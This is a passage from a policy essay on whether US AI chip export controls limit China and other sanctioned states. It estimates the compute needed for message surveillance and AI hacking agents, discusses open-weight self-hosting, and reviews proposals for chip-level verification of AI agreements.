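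Somala therefore wanted to ban the H20, which Nvidia could still sell freely to China at the time. Somala writes that the chip generates up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100 on some workloads. Speed matters less for inference than for training, so a chip can stay useful for years after newer ones appear. A late ban leaves the buyer with a large stock of usable chips, which is an argument for acting early.

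Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Congress in *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025) that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3. He said it left out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of serving users, though many commentators had taken it as proof that AI no longer needed huge numbers of chips. He cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Allen accepted that the controls had partly failed to hold back Chinese AI, but blamed how Washington had designed and enforced them. He wanted it to stop large-scale smuggling and slow Huawei's production.

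Chris McGuire's forecast that Huawei will make only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027 supports the same side. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also takes that side and opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

This argument overstates the effect on a single agency. Screening 100 million messages takes 85 B200s, and no plausible tightening of export controls would keep so few chips out of China. Together they have about 3 million TPP, a quarter of what a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule. Somala himself notes that much of China's computing power sits in scattered clusters that are poorly suited to training but can run finished models, and this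 screening would need a cluster of only eleven servers.

The H20 is also less useful for screening than Somala's comparison suggests. Its faster memory helps when a model writes long answers for a few users, but in screening the model mostly reads text, which depends more on arithmetic speed. A police force screening messages in bulk might need up to seven times as many H20s as H100s, so the TPP limit in the American rules affects screening more than it affects a chatbot.

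For agents, the argument is much stronger. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* sides with Patel and quotes Huang's answer that China has "plenty of compute already". By the agent calculation above, a thousand hackers need between 130 and 480 B300s, and a million need between 130,000 and 480,000. The B300s for a million hackers are equivalent to at least half a million H100s, which is most of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips. China therefore has enough compute for a thousand hackers, as Huang's answer implies, but running a million would leave it little for anything else.

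More chips can also make up for a weaker model, at least on some tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3 from July 2026. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. If the attempts were independent, K3 would need 22 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success, whereas a closed model would need two or three. A state with enough chips could make the extra attempts, though they would also give defenders more chances to notice. On a second test, which asked the models to exploit 41 real flaws in a browser component, K3 never gained full control and the best closed models did so about 20 times, so extra attempts may be of little help on that kind of task.

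Somala also makes a calculation that would worry supporters of the controls if it were stronger. If China had one-fifteenth of the United States' hardware but used it 30 times more efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. The 30 comes from DeepSeek's R1, which Somala puts at about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. But this figure seems to compare prices, and OpenAI's price may have included a large profit. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, reports nearly the same ratio for prices, with DeepSeek charging about 4% of what OpenAI did. DeepSeek also published its methods. Rhodium expects competitors to adopt them and build bigger models with the savings, so China would not keep the efficiency advantage for long.

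### The case that controls backfire

Huang has made the opposite case for years. In May 2025 he called export control "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). By then, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, from 95% at the start of the Biden administration. Huang later said the policy had "largely backfired" because giving up so large a market speeds up China's drive for self-sufficiency (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). He also argues that China can make up for slower chips by using more of them, as Huawei does in its CloudMatrix system, and that Chinese developers would then build AI on non-American technology (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang nearly lost his composure when pressed*).

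Huang also opposes restrictions on the models. In July 2026, when some US officials and AI companies wanted to keep Chinese open models out of the United States, he told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used" (Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026)). Nvidia profits from selling chips to China and from every open model that runs on its hardware, which is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, though they may be right.

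Academic support comes from *Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 paper by Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley. They examined the training code of Hunyuan-Large, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a way of moving data directly between chips that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. Only a few types of chip fit all three, and Tencent's own notes named the H20. Tencent had thus trained one of the best open models of its time on a chip that American rules allowed.

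Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software keeps weakening any limit on hardware. Tencent, for example, used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic and a program that splits the model's parameters, gradients and optimiser data among many chips and ordinary memory. Gupta and colleagues expect that if Washington lowers the limit, manufacturers will again design chips just below it. They propose instead that the US government define the uses it fears most, then train its own models on restricted hardware to find out how well China could carry them out.

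Their argument considers which chip Tencent used, but not how many it needed or how long the training took. Gupta and colleagues say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but according to Nvidia's specifications it has only about a seventh for the 16-bit arithmetic that Tencent used. A company can still train a good model on H20s, but it needs several times as many chips or several times as long.

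Huang's claim that China has "plenty of compute" has the same weakness. It holds for the first six tasks in the table, but a government that wanted a model to reason about every message in a country of 100 million people would need between 55,000 and 350,000 chips. DeepSeek had to limit its V4 service in spring 2026 for lack of chips. Chinese companies also pay smugglers 50% above the American price, which they would have little reason to do if China had plenty.

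It is less clear whether the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes how Chinese developers treated Huawei's and Cambricon's chips as a serious option only after they lost reliable access to Nvidia's. By autumn 2025, DeepSeek's new models ran on both companies' chips from the day they were released, and Baidu had continued training a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips. Like Meinhardt and colleagues, Hugging Face credits the shortage with encouraging more efficient model designs. Those designs are now in the open models that Russia and Iran can download, so the controls on China may have made self-hosting easier for other sanctioned states.

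But Hugging Face describes a correlation, and notes that China had long planned to make its own chips. Huawei launched its first Ascend in 2018, four years before the controls. Events in 2026 also suggest that lifting the controls would not slow Huawei much. When Washington allowed H200 exports, Beijing restricted imports, leaving hundreds of thousands of the chips waiting in Hong Kong. According to Rhodium Group, American policymakers had accepted by early 2025 that faster Chinese self-reliance was a drawback of the controls. They were counting on China's factories to still fall short. Huawei's output has shrunk relative to Nvidia's, which suggests that so far they have.

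### Scale and access

Other researchers distinguish between limiting how much a state does with AI and preventing it from using a given model at all, which both sides tend to confuse. They think chip controls can do the first but not the second.

The theoretical basis comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper describes two effects of such progress: an *access effect*, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, in which the same budget buys better performance. A country that spends a hundred times as much as another benefits from both, so it can stay ahead even as its old achievements become cheap for everyone.

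Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that everyone has to train their own systems. They acknowledge that open weights remove this requirement, because the developer has already paid for the training. A sanctioned state then needs only enough hardware to run the model, so it benefits from the access effect much sooner.

Running a model of fixed quality is also getting cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that prices have fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. For the quality of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, the price fell 280-fold in just under two years. Hardware costs fell only about 30% a year, which explains a factor of two. Most of the remaining 140-fold came from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. A state under embargo cannot buy the newer chips, but it can download the models and software.

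If the number of chips needed for the message-reading job fell ninefold in a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, it would drop from 85 B200s to about ten. Even a state that never gets another chip could read more messages each year by replacing its model with a newer, smaller one. But the best models are getting larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 fits on one H200 server, while K3 needs two. A state with few chips should therefore find old tasks easier and the newest models harder to host.

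Woodward and Rogoyski make the same distinction for countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. They think most of these countries can control the inference they depend on but cannot keep pace in training, where leading-edge costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. They wrote after the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, in June 2026, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The US government can cut off access to closed models in this way, but not to a copy of K3 that a ministry runs on its own hardware.

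Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Part III*, which discusses verifying international AI agreements with a secure processor on every AI chip that could check or limit what the chip does. They conclude that a cheat would have to tamper with many chips to break rules on developing new models, but only a few to break rules on running or fine-tuning a model, though doing so on a large scale takes more. They also expect that an agreement could exempt consumer graphics cards and that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered hardware. They accept this because their main concern is the most powerful models. But these exempt and unregistered chips matter a great deal to a population under surveillance, since about 90 gaming cards can filter 100 million messages a day.

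*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run requires. The limit is meant to prevent secret training, but 128 B200s are more than enough for the message-reading job. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring all inference difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model.

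The distinction between scale and access is the most useful of these ideas, but the two are not fully separate. V4-Pro is too large to run at all on North Korea's four old graphics cards. K3's test results also suggest that scale can increase ability, because a state that can make 22 attempts at a network may get into one that would keep out a state with a single attempt. Somala's side is right about such tasks. Repetition helps less with reading messages, since rereading the same text adds little.

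### Power over rivals and power over citizens

One reply to worries about self-hosting is that countries with more chips will stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these countries can use their lead for defence. Their stronger models could find and fix security flaws before weaker models exploit them, and they could run more copies to watch for attacks. This could work even once models stop improving, because they could still run more copies. Pilz and colleagues warn that the approach may fail in fields that favour the attacker, such as biology, where a very capable model might not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one had helped to design.

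The reply makes sense for conflicts between states. If Russian hackers use K3 against an American bank, the bank can defend itself with a better model on more chips. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides, which the controls help preserve.

Citizens whose government reads their messages have no data centre to counter the government's, and a better model in California doesn't help them. The government also controls the police and often the telephone network. Encryption protects citizens better than foreign AI does, because a model cannot read a message that the state cannot decrypt, however many chips the state has. But that protection lasts only while people can use encrypted services and keep the police from searching their phones.

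Surveillance may not need a very good model either. Pilz and colleagues cite content filters as a task with a practical ceiling, since a weak language model may already detect most of the targeted phrases. A state that has reached that ceiling loses little by being years behind the best models.

Mistakes also matter less to such a government than to a bank or a hospital. A filter that wrongly flags one message in a thousand produces 100,000 false alarms a day if it scans 100 million messages daily. A court that required evidence would throw most of them out, but a secret police force can question some of the senders anyway, and people who know this may become careful about what they write. The extra errors from using an older or smaller model therefore mainly harm the people who are wrongly accused.
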